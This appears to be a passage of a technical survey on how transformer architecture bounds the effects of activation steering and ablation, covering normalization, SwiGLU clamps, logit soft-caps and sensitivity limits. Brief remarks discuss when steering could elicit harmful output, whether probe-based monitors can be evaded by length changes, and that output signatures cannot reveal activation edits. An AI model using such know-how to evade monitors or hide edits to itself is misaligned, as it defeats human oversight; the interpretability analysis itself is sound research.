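$$M_{\text{attn}}=\max_k|\gamma_k|\,\sqrt d\;\sum_h \|W_O^hW_V^h\|.$$

The sum runs over heads, and $\|W_O^hW_V^h\|$ is the largest factor by which head $h$ stretches a vector. Bias terms add a constant. If the radius is 128, as in the earlier example, and each of 32 heads stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1, $M_{\text{attn}}$ is 4,096. Real outputs should be much shorter, since 32 heads rarely all write in the same direction.

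Like the earlier limit on value vectors, these bounds cover edits to the residual stream but not edits to the KV cache.

### What the bound implies at edited and unedited positions

Suppose an operator adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at one position and one layer. Consider a later position $i$ that the operator did not edit. At the layer of the edit, its vector is the same with and without the edit. From there on, the two runs differ only in what the later branches add. A branch can add a vector of length $M_b$ in one run and the opposite vector in the other, so

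$$\|\tilde x_i^{\,\text{final}}-x_i^{\,\text{final}}\|\le 2\sum_{b\ \text{later}}M_b,$$

where the tilde marks the edited run. This holds for any $\alpha$, as long as both runs process the same tokens. Positions before the edited one don't change at all, because attention reads only backwards.

At the edited position the final stream is

$$\tilde x^{\,\text{final}}=x+\alpha v+R(\alpha),\qquad \|R(\alpha)\|\le\sum_{b\ \text{later}}M_b.$$

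Here $x$ is the stream just before the edit and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later branches add. The term $\alpha v$ grows without limit, but the later layers' response to it is bounded, so they can't cancel an edit longer than $2\sum M_b$, though they may cancel a shorter one. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem builds on the same combination of an unbounded sum and a bounded response.

The bound at unedited positions is often vacuous. The final normalization keeps only the direction of the stream, and a vector of length $L$ that moves by $\delta<L$ turns by at most $\arcsin(\delta/L)$. If $\sum M_b=50$, the final stream moves by at most $2\sum M_b=100$, so a stream of length 200 turns by at most 30 degrees. But if $2\sum M_b$ is larger than $L$, the bound allows the final vector to point anywhere. Since $L$ is at most $\|x\|+\sum M_b$, the bound can exclude a direction only if $\|x\|>\sum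 M_b$, meaning the stream is already longer than anything the later layers could add to it. That is most plausible for edits in the last few layers, or for weights with unusually small branch bounds.

Later layers also respond appreciably to edits at the strengths people use. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning and followed their effects through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector added after the first layer shifts every token's state identically at that point, but the later layers' responses made the shifts differ between tokens. The average cosine similarity between a token's shift and the mean shift fell to 0.31 by layer 25 of 27 (counting from 0), then rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

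### The limit of very strong steering

In Proposition 4.1, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved how the logits of a pre-norm transformer behave as $\alpha$ grows, assuming a nonzero steering vector at every position. The proof follows from the decomposition above.

The logits at a steered position are

$$z(\alpha)=W_U\,N_f\big(x+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big).$$

Dividing the input of RMSNorm by a positive number doesn't change the output, apart from the negligible effect of the constant in the denominator. For $\alpha>0$ we can therefore divide by $\alpha$:

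$$z(\alpha)=W_U\,N_f\Big(v+\frac{x+R(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The numerator of the fraction is never longer than $\|x\|+\sum M_b$, so the fraction tends to zero. Normalization is continuous at $v$ because $v$ isn't zero. Hence

$$z(\alpha)\to W_U\,N_f(v)\quad\text{as }\alpha\to+\infty,$$

and the same argument gives $W_UN_f(-v)$ as $\alpha\to-\infty$. For LayerNorm, $v$ must still be nonzero after its mean is subtracted. With RMSNorm the two limits are exact opposites, so the likeliest token at one extreme is the least likely at the other.

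The paper proves that $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded without giving a size. Given the branch bounds, the proof also yields a rate. The angle $\theta$ between the final stream and $v$ satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|x\|+\sum M_b}{\alpha\|v\|}$$

once the right-hand side is below 1. If the numerator is 1,100, an edit of length 11,000 brings the final stream to within 6 degrees of $v$.

The proposition requires steering every position because it describes the logits at all positions, but the proof for any one position uses only the vector added there. Steering the last position is therefore enough to fix the next-token distribution, though the operator has to keep steering each new position as the model writes. At an unsteered position, the first consequence applies instead. The logits there generally also converge as $\alpha$ grows, because the steered positions' normalized states converge, but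 the limit still depends on the prompt through that position's own residual stream.

The limit $W_UN_f(v)$ is finite and gives valid next-token probabilities, but it does not depend on $x$, so the prompt has no influence on them. If the operator steers every position during generation, each new token comes from the same distribution regardless of the tokens before it. Always picking the most likely token would then repeat one token forever, and sampling would produce unrelated words.

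An edit with a bounded effect can still make the model useless. Extreme steering also doesn't help someone trying to extract dangerous instructions, because the output can't answer a question that no longer affects it. Harmful behavior is more likely at intermediate strengths, which the limit does not describe, because the prompt still affects the output there while the edit changes how the model responds.

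### Steering strength in eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied intermediate strengths, first in a simplified model and then in eleven real ones. In the simplified model the logits are linear in $\alpha$, with no normalization and no later layers. Steering changes token $z$'s probability from $p_z$ to

$$p_z(\alpha)=\frac{p_z\,e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_{w}p_w\,e^{\alpha m_w}},$$

where $m_z$ measures how much likelier the token is in texts with the target concept than in texts without it. The derivative is $p_z(\alpha)\,(m_z-\bar m(\alpha))$, with $\bar m(\alpha)$ the current average of $m$ over the vocabulary. This average rises with $\alpha$. A token's probability therefore rises until the average passes its own $m_z$, and then falls.

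Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and have $m$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. The second token rises to 32% at $\alpha=2.25$ but falls to 6% at $\alpha=5$, where the third token has 94%. So even if an edit makes the desired token more likely, a stronger edit may make it less likely.

The simplified model makes strong assumptions: each context contains one concept, each concept is a separate set of tokens, and training has matched the data perfectly. The real models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. For each of 12 concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed a steering vector from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. Most concept-related tokens rose and fell in probability as predicted, but a few kept rising. The pattern also appeared when they steered only the last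 position. When they steered early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were less related to the concept.

For overall performance they used cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The simplified model gives, for small $\alpha$,

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(m)},$$

where the bar averages over contexts. Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the damage. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum. On a million tokens of web text, all the models showed this U-shape near zero, and the loss levelled off at large strengths, as the proposition implies.

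Sinii and colleagues' best single steering vector raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 40.1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts global performance, which is fair for text like the training data but doesn't extend to every task.

The probability that the output contained the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Another model judged this and was told to accept any word related to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score at large $\alpha$ does not rule out the collapse described above. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards "evil", the judge wrongly counted words like "cold" and "sad", which made the curve rise early. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

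At $\alpha=200$, a saturated model can emit words related to a behaviour without performing it. Steering towards "joy" favoured "happiness" and "laughter", roughly as expected. Steering towards "lying" favoured "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", but a model that emits these words isn't telling a lie. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens, then searching below it for the best trade-off between concept and cross-entropy.

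### Angle and length

The approach to the limit is gradual. If the stream $h$ is perpendicular to $v$, adding a vector of length $s$ turns it by $\arctan(s/\|h\|)$. For $\|h\|=100$:

| Length of the edit | Angle turned | Original component left after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 50 | 27° | 89% |
| 100 | 45° | 71% |
| 300 | 72° | 32% |
| 1,000 | 84° | 10% |
| 10,000 | 89.4° | 1% |

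The first 100 units of the edit turn the vector 45 degrees, and the next 900 turn it only 39 more. Over those 900 units, though, the part of the normalized vector that came from the prompt shrinks by a factor of seven, so a small change in angle at large edit sizes isn't evidence that the edit has stopped doing damage. If $v$ points against $h$ instead, the sum can pass close to zero, where a small change in the edit can greatly change the normalized vector.

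The same $\alpha$ also turns different positions by different angles, because their streams have different lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on normalized states did about as well as probes trained on raw states, while probes given only the length performed near chance. A monitor that normalizes its input would therefore lose little accuracy on these concepts, and nobody could trigger or evade it by changing the length alone.

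They then replaced each state, three quarters of the way through the network, with

$$y=\beta\,\|x\|\left(c\,\hat v+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\hat u\right),$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat v$. The number $c$ sets the cosine with the steering direction and $\beta$ scales the length. At $c=0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the values of $\beta$ tested.

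Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. The architecture makes this hard to accept as it stands, because the next branch normalizes its input and so receives the same vector for every $\beta$. What changes is the sum. If $b_1,b_2,\dots$ are the outputs of the later branches, then

$$\beta x+b_1+b_2+\dots=\beta\left(x+\frac{b_1}{\beta}+\frac{b_2}{\beta}+\dots\right),$$

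and every later normalization removes the factor in front. Lengthening the state at all positions by 20% is therefore equivalent to weakening all later branches by a sixth. On this reading, the last quarter of the network responds badly to a strongly rotated state, and turning it down helps. That is a guess about the cause, but the equivalence itself is exact up to the small constant in the denominator.

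Ordinary additive steering lengthens the state. To reach $c=0.7$ from a perpendicular start, the added vector must be about as long as the state, and the sum is 1.4 times as long. The extra length may explain why additive steering, with strength set per token, did less damage at high $c$ than rotation at constant length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because restoring the original length afterwards hardly mattered when Aparin and Gaintseva used one fixed strength for all tokens.

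Normalization can apparently also limit the effect of a useful edit. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors one at a time, each at a different layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors at layers 22 and 25 reached average scores of 35.5 and 38.2, while those at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21. They then trained vectors at points between layers 24 and 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization closed most of the gap, and they concluded that passing through this normalization limited the edit's effect.

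The insertion point is informative, but moving it changes two things at once. A vector inserted after the normalization enters only the attention layer, while a vector added before it also stays in the residual stream. The normalization is also unlikely to be a general barrier, since vectors from earlier layers pass through the same normalization and work well. With greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), the two weak layers scored 31.4 and 33.4 against 40.8 for layer 25, so part of the gap came from the randomness of sampling. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no comparable dip in scores in its middle layers.

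### Why removing a component can have little effect

Removing the component of $x$ along $\hat v$ shortens $x$, so the next normalization scales up everything that remains by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between $x$ and $\hat v$. This factor is 1.05 for $c=0.3$ and 1.25 for $c=0.6$.

Researchers noticed the effect while studying self-repair. When they delete an attention head, the output often changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this across several model families on general text, and they traced part of it to the final normalization. If $\rho$ is the length of the final stream before the deletion divided by its length after, and no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

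$$\Delta z=(\rho-1)\,z+\rho\,\Delta_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Say the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5. Deleting the head would lower the logit to 9.5, but with $\rho=1.02$ it ends at 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. With $\rho=1.06$ the logit would rise to 10.07, even though the deleted head had supported the right answer.

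The ratio is usually above 1 because a head that supports the right token tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zero. Averaged over many layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise treating this figure as a rough indication. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, and setting negative values to zero raises the average.

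Two studies from 2026 attribute a smaller role to normalization. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Deleting all three lowers the logit margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

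To isolate the effect of rescaling, Gong and colleagues repeated the deletion with every normalization's denominator frozen at its original value. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance, so rescaling contributes to their response but is not its main cause. The other heads' average growth fell from near zero to below zero, and the score for ranking backups above other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect).

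They also removed the three heads gradually. At 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% removal, the backup heads' outputs were 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% longer than normal. The increase is nearly linear, with no sign that the backup heads switch on only once the main heads fail.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose an explanation for such gradual responses. They asked four models whether factual statements were true and changed the neurons that carried most of the verdict. A dose of $\lambda=1$ leaves such a neuron alone, $\lambda=-1$ gives it the value it has on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda=0$ is halfway between. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the verdict followed

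$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+g_r\lambda$$

between $-1$ and $1$. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $g_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope already pushes against the signal in the unedited model. Deleting the signal removes what it was pushing against, which looks like a repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to renormalization.

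The 30%, the 19% that Gong and colleagues' freezing removed, and the 4.5% measure different things. Replacing a whole head's output can shorten the stream noticeably. Moving one or two neurons to the values they take on an almost identical sentence probably changes the stream's length very little, so normalization has little to rescale. The evidence best supports the view that normalization's share of the compensation depends on how much the edit shortens the stream, and that most of the compensation in the 2026 experiments had other causes. The linear trend in Ahmad and colleagues' results can't continue indefinitely, because the branch bound limits what any later layer can add. In their experiments, the response levelled off beyond $\lambda=-1$.

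For safety work, this means a small drop after deleting a component is weak evidence that the component was unimportant. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization during the test or not using zero as the replacement value.

### Where the normalization sits

All of this assumed the pre-norm arrangement. Two other placements give different limits. In the table, $f$ is the attention or MLP layer.

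| Placement | Update | Limit on what the branch adds | What happens to $\alpha v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x+f(N(x))$ | $M$, computed from the weights of $f$ | stays in the stream at full length |
| Norm on the branch output as well | $x+N_{\text{out}}(f(N(x)))$ | $\max_k\lvert\gamma_{\text{out},k}\rvert\,\sqrt d$ | stays in the stream at full length |
| Post-norm | $N(x+f(x))$ | none for $f$ itself, but the new state has limited length | rescaled together with $x$ |

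When a model normalizes each branch's output, as Gemma 2 does, $M$ follows directly from the learned gain. If $d=4096$ and the largest gain is 0.5, then $M=32$, and 40 later branches can add at most 1,280 in total. The attention example at the start of this section allowed 4,096 for a single branch. The limit also applies to edits to the KV cache, because the attention layer's output passes through the norm before it reaches the stream.

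A single unusually large gain can make this bound loose. If one gain is 5 and the other 4,095 are 0.5, the bound is 320, but a vector with coordinates of similar size comes out with length about 32. Reaching 320 would require nearly all of the branch's output to fall on that one coordinate. A proof must still cover that case unless something else rules it out.

Post-norm, the original transformer's arrangement, limits the length of the state itself, including at edited positions, but it shrinks the prompt's part of the state along with everything else. In a pre-norm model, an operator can subtract the edit $\alpha v$ a few layers later and get back the original stream plus whatever the layers in between added. After a post-norm rescaling, subtracting the same $\alpha v$ removes too much, because the state now contains only a shrunken copy of it.

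Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to post-norm models either, because $f$ takes the raw stream as input and its output can grow with $\alpha$. Strong steering at every position still generally erases the prompt, since the next normalization makes the vectors at all positions nearly identical. But the remaining layers process these vectors before the unembedding, so the final logits are no longer simply $W_UN_f(v)$.

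Aparin and Gaintseva found that residual stream length varied much more between prompts in Gemma-2-9B than in the Llama and Qwen models, and they suggest that Gemma's "post-norm architecture" is the reason. Post-norm in the original sense would make the lengths more uniform, but Gemma 2 uses a different arrangement. Its output norms limit each branch's contribution, but the length of the sum can still vary, since two vectors of length 32 can add up to a vector of any length from 0 to 64. The suggestion may be right for this arrangement, but they tested only one Gemma model and did not vary the placement of its norms.

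## Bounded activations, capped logits and the output layer

Averaging gave an explicit bound for the attention branch, but the argument for the MLP showed only that some finite $M$ exists. The usual nonlinearities have no upper limit, so an MLP's bound has to come from its normalized input and its weights. ReLU returns any positive input unchanged, and GELU does almost the same for large positive inputs. SwiGLU, the usual choice in recent models, multiplies two functions of the input, so its output can grow with the input's square.

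### An explicit bound for a SwiGLU MLP

A SwiGLU MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\,g\odot\mathrm{sig}(g)\odot p\,\big],\qquad g=W_{\text{gate}}u,\quad p=W_{\text{up}}u,\qquad \mathrm{sig}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Let $R$ be the greatest length of the normalized input, which is $\max_k|\gamma_k|\sqrt d$ for RMSNorm. Since $\mathrm{sig}$ lies between 0 and 1, no entry of $g\odot\mathrm{sig}(g)$ is larger than $\|W_{\text{gate}}\|R$. The vector $p$ has length at most $\|W_{\text{up}}\|R$, and multiplying its coordinates by numbers no larger than $\|W_{\text{gate}}\|R$ lengthens it by at most that factor. Hence

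$$M_{\text{MLP}}=\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,\|W_{\text{gate}}\|\,\|W_{\text{up}}\|\,R^2,$$

where each norm is again the matrix's largest stretching factor. The same formula covers GeGLU, which uses GELU in the gate. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, a paper on reinforcement learning, derive nearly this bound but leave the largest gate entry as an unspecified constant. The length of the longest row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, times $R$, is a valid value for it and usually a tighter one than $\|W_{\text{gate}}\|R$.

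With $R=128$, as in the earlier examples, and all three norms equal to 1, the bound is 16,384. With norms of 5, it is about 2 million. The product can reach the bound only if $g$ and $p$ are both concentrated on the same hidden coordinate. If they are spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, the product has length about 164 with norms of 1.

Measured outputs are much closer to the second case. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that MLP outputs in a Llama 3.2 model were 40% to 70% as long as the whole block's output, depending on the layer. If the block's output had length 100, the MLP's would have length 40 to 70, while the guaranteed upper bound would be in the thousands. As with attention scores, though, an edit can push outputs beyond such measurements, including the 95th percentiles on held-out text that Miao and colleagues call a "worst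 case".

Training can make the weight norms smaller. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained the norms of all weight matrices in a 145-million-parameter transformer and trained it without normalization layers. Its largest activation entry on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in an ordinary model of equal accuracy. The bound they proved on the constrained model's sensitivity to its input was still $10^{264}$.

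### Clamps inside the MLP

Very large SwiGLU activations also cause problems in training, so several developers now limit them. *PowLU* (2026) attributes the problem to the gate, where $\mathrm{sig}(g)$ approaches 1 for large $g$, leaving the product unbounded. The paper's replacement function limits activations for large positive inputs and performed competitively with plain and clipped SwiGLU in models of 7.9 and 124 billion parameters.

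The simplest remedy is to clip. In Hugging Face's code for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, each entry of the hidden vector is

$$(\bar p+1)\,\bar g\;\mathrm{sig}(1.702\,\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\min(g,7),\quad \bar p=\min(\max(p,-7),7),$$

with the constants taken from the documentation of LLM Compressor, a compression library. The gate needs no lower clamp because $g\,\mathrm{sig}(1.702g)$ never falls below about $-0.16$. No entry can therefore exceed $8\times7=56$. Teaching material from Oakland University lists 2,880 hidden coordinates per expert, so the hidden vector is never longer than $56\sqrt{2880}\approx3{,}005$, and

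$$M_{\text{expert}}\le 3{,}005\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|+\|b_{\text{down}}\|.$$

The bound does not depend on the gate and up matrices or on the normalization. For an unclamped SwiGLU layer of the same width, with a largest gain of 2 and gate and up norms of 5, the bound would have 288,000 in place of 3,005.

Two large Chinese models of 2026 have similar limits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that clamping $p$ to $[-10,10]$ and capping the gate at 10 throughout training removed outliers without hurting performance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a smooth version called SiTU-GLU, and SemiAnalysis lists its two limits as 4 and 25. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights in July 2026.

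| Model | One entry of the hidden vector | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | $(\bar p+1)\,\bar g\,\mathrm{sig}(1.702\,\bar g)$, clipped at 7 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | $g\,\mathrm{sig}(g)\,p$, with $g\le10$ and $\lvert p\rvert\le10$ | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | $4\tanh(g/4)\;\mathrm{sig}(g)\;25\tanh(p/25)$ | 100 |

The caps seem to do little harm to performance. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) trained two 393-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens, one with SwiGLU and one with SiTU-GLU. The capped model scored 34.9% against 34.2% on one information-extraction benchmark and 24.5% against 25.9% on another. The comparison used one random seed at a small scale, so it can't settle whether the caps help or hurt.

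Clamps make $M$ much smaller and easier to compute, but it is still too large for the earlier guarantee about unedited positions. That guarantee requires the residual stream's norm to exceed the total norm the later branches could add. Ten gpt-oss experts in successive layers, with $\|W_{\text{down}}\|=1$, could together add a norm of 30,000. A clamp also doesn't limit edits made after it, so an operator who sets a hidden coordinate to 10,000 just before $W_{\text{down}}$ gets the full effect.

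Gemma 2 also normalizes each branch's output, which sets a tighter limit. Computing $M$ from its weights requires adding one to the stored parameter to get the gain, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out. In the 9B model, with $d=3584$, a largest stored value of 1 gives $M\approx120$, whereas using the stored value as the gain would give 60.

### Soft-capped scores and logits

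*Gemma 2* (2024) also caps two kinds of score with the function

$$s\leftarrow c\,\tanh(s/c),$$

using $c=50$ for attention scores and $c=30$ for the final logits. Scores near zero pass almost unchanged, and none leaves the interval from $-c$ to $c$.

The attention cap limits scores to $B=50$, but the earlier dilution bound was already useless at $B=10$. With $B=50$ and Gemma 2's context of 8,192 tokens, one token can take all but $3\times10^{-40}$ of a head's attention.

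Moonshot decided against soft-capping attention scores a year before it put tanh caps into Kimi K3's MLPs. *Kimi K2* (2025) calls soft-capping insufficient to keep the scores from exploding, and its training method, MuonClip, constrains the query and key weights instead. The model therefore has no cap on these scores at inference, so any limit on them has to come from the norms of the trained weights.

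The cap on the final logits limits probabilities directly. Take a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A token is least likely when its own logit is $-30$ and all the others are $30$:

$$p_{\min}=\frac{e^{-30}}{e^{-30}+255{,}999\,e^{30}}\approx3\times10^{-32}.$$

In the opposite case, one logit is $30$ and all the others are $-30$. The others then share

$$1-p_{\max}\approx255{,}999\,e^{-60}\approx2\times10^{-21}.$$

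Because the logits are capped, no edit can make a token impossible or completely certain. But the cap excludes almost no behaviour. If a service sampled a trillion tokens a day, a token always at the minimum probability would appear about once every $10^{17}$ years. To keep every token's probability below one half, $c$ would have to be about 6.2, and a model with that cap could never be confident, even about the second half of a familiar name. The cap also can't change which token is most likely, because tanh preserves order.

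Gemma 2's logit cap changes how strongly the output responds to an edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, took pairs of prompts that call for different next tokens and measured the raw logits for those two tokens at the midpoint between the prompts' final states. Their median magnitude was 42, or 1.4 times the cap of 30. The capping function has a slope of 0.22 there, so raising a raw logit by 1 raises the capped logit by only about 0.22.

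Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a cap can make the effect of large edits stronger than a gradient predicts. They copied one direction of the final state from one prompt's run into the other's and searched for the direction with the largest average effect on the odds between the two tokens. With the cap, the largest effect was reliably above its gradient-based estimate in 47 of 71 tasks, with a median ratio of 1.26. When they removed the cap without changing the weights, the effect was not reliably above the estimate in any task. The estimate uses the slope at the halfway point, where the curve is flat, whereas the edit also moves the logits through steeper parts. Gradients may therefore underestimate the effect of an edit on a capped model.

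### Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, a 2025 proposal for replacing normalization layers altogether, uses the same function:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(ax)+\beta,$$

with a learned number $a$ and learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Every coordinate of the tanh lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the output has length at most $\max_k|\gamma_k|\sqrt d+\|\beta\|$. This is the bound for LayerNorm, and every branch bound derived from it carries over.

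Under RMSNorm, a large edit to one coordinate shrinks all the others, whereas Dynamic Tanh treats each coordinate separately. If $v$ is nonzero in only ten coordinates, strong steering along $v$ saturates those ten, and the others still carry information from the prompt into the next layer. If $v$ has no zero coordinates, the output tends to $\gamma\odot\mathrm{sign}(v)+\beta$ as steering gets stronger, and this limit depends on the signs of $v$'s coordinates but not on their magnitudes. The earlier result that strong steering erases the prompt therefore holds for dense steering vectors but can fail for sparse ones.

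### The shape of the logits

Most models have no logit cap, but the final normalization still limits their logits. Let $a_t$ be token $t$'s row of $W_U$ after multiplication by the final gains. With RMSNorm and no bias, the logit is

$$z_t=\sqrt d\;a_t\cdot\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the final residual stream scaled to length one. It is therefore at most $\sqrt d\,\|a_t\|$, a value it reaches when $\hat x$ points along $a_t$. With $d=4096$ and $\|a_t\|=1$, the maximum is 64.

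The same reasoning limits the gap between the logits of two tokens to $\sqrt d\,\|a_s-a_t\|$. If the rows $a_s$ and $a_t$ differ by only 0.01 in norm, the gap never exceeds 0.64, and neither token can be more than 1.9 times as likely as the other. No edit to the residual stream can exceed this bound, but the bound only rules out a strong preference between two tokens that the model hardly distinguishes.

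The logits are jointly confined much more tightly than these separate limits suggest. The vectors $\hat x$ form a sphere, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. The logit vector has one entry per token (256,128 in Gemma 2), but before capping it always lies on an ellipsoid in a space of only $d$ dimensions (2,304 for the 2B model). *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) gives the details. LayerNorm removes one more dimension, and the small constant in the normalization's denominator puts real outputs slightly inside the surface.

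Finlayson and colleagues use the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. They map the log-probabilities back through the inverse of the output layer and check whether the result has length one. Among four open models, the one that generated the output always gave the length closest to one, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished Olmo 2 from its previous checkpoint. The signature is hard for outsiders to forge because they would first have to fit the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs to do this for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost over \$16 million.

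This check can't reveal an activation edit, because any edit before the final normalization yields another point on the same ellipsoid. Even a heavily steered model's outputs therefore carry a valid signature. The ellipsoid excludes almost all conceivable probability distributions, but most behaviour depends on which tokens rank near the top, and the ellipsoid restricts that much less.

### Tokens that can never come first

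The geometry can rule out some top choices. Suppose $d=2$ and three tokens have rows $(0,2)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$. A fourth token has the row $(0,\,0.5)$, which lies inside the triangle formed by the others and equals half the first row plus a quarter of each of the other two. Its logit is then always

$$z_4=\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac14z_2+\tfrac14z_3,$$

and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. In general, if a token's row lies in the interior of the convex hull of the other rows, no final state makes it the top choice. Its probability can never exceed one half, because some other token is always at least as likely.

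Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that no hidden state can rank first. For each token, they ran a fast search for a state that ranks it first, starting with the token's own row of the output matrix. If that failed, they used a linear program, which either finds such a state or proves that none exists. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. These tokens were rare, noisy vocabulary entries.

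The models had vocabularies in the tens of thousands and final states of 256 to 1,024 dimensions. Current models have larger vocabularies, which makes interior rows more likely, but also wider states, which makes them less likely. Token $t$ is reachable if $a_t\cdot a_t>a_s\cdot a_t$ for every other token $s$, so the owner of a model can settle most cases with one matrix product.

If the output layer has no bias, fixing the length of the final state doesn't prevent any additional token from ranking first, because rescaling a state multiplies all logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order the same. With a bias, including the one that LayerNorm's learned offset creates, rescaling can change the order, and a token may rank first only for states longer than the normalization allows.

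In a pre-norm model, an operator can force any reachable token by choosing a $v$ for which $W_UN_f(v)$ gives that token the largest logit and making $\alpha$ large enough. This follows from the limit of strong steering described earlier, and it works from any layer and after any prompt. A word whose own token is unreachable can still appear in the text if the model can spell it with other tokens.

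## Sensitivity bounds and how they multiply through depth

The limits so far cap the effect of an edit of any size, so they are weak for small edits. If a later state can move by at most 2,000, that cap alone doesn't rule out an edit of length 0.001 moving it that far. Proving that small edits have small effects requires a Lipschitz constant.

### Why attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues' proof that dot-product attention has no finite constant over unbounded inputs is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let every token be a single number and every matrix in the head equal 1. A position with value $q$ reads two other tokens, at $R$ and $-R$, and we ignore the weight it gives itself. The scores are $qR$ and $-qR$, so the output is

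$$o=\frac{R\,e^{qR}-R\,e^{-qR}}{e^{qR}+e^{-qR}}=R\tanh(qR).$$

At $q=0$ the two tokens get equal weight and the output is 0. With $R=10$, moving $q$ to 0.1 moves the output to 7.6. With $R=100$, moving $q$ to 0.01 moves it to 76. The slope at $q=0$ is $R^2$, because larger inputs both separate the scores faster and put the values further apart. This slope grows without limit as $R$ increases, even though averaging still keeps the output between $-R$ and $R$.

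In more dimensions, let $A=W_K^{\top}W_Q/\sqrt k$. The output's derivative with respect to the query input is

$$W_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(x)\,A,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p(x)$ is the covariance of the input vectors under the attention weights. It is large when a head divides its attention between tokens that are far apart. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't help.

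Attention's sensitivity is unbounded because of the product of query and key that forms the scores, not because of softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half in every $p$-norm, where earlier work usually assumed 1. For example, when $p=1$, raising a single score by a small amount $e$ raises that token's weight by at most about $e/4$ and lowers the other tokens' weights by the same total, so the weights change by at most about $e/2$ altogether.

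Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs of a given length $n$, provided that queries and keys share one matrix. Their upper bound on that constant grows like $\sqrt n\log n$. An operator can't make this change to a trained dot-product model without retraining it.

### Attention on bounded inputs

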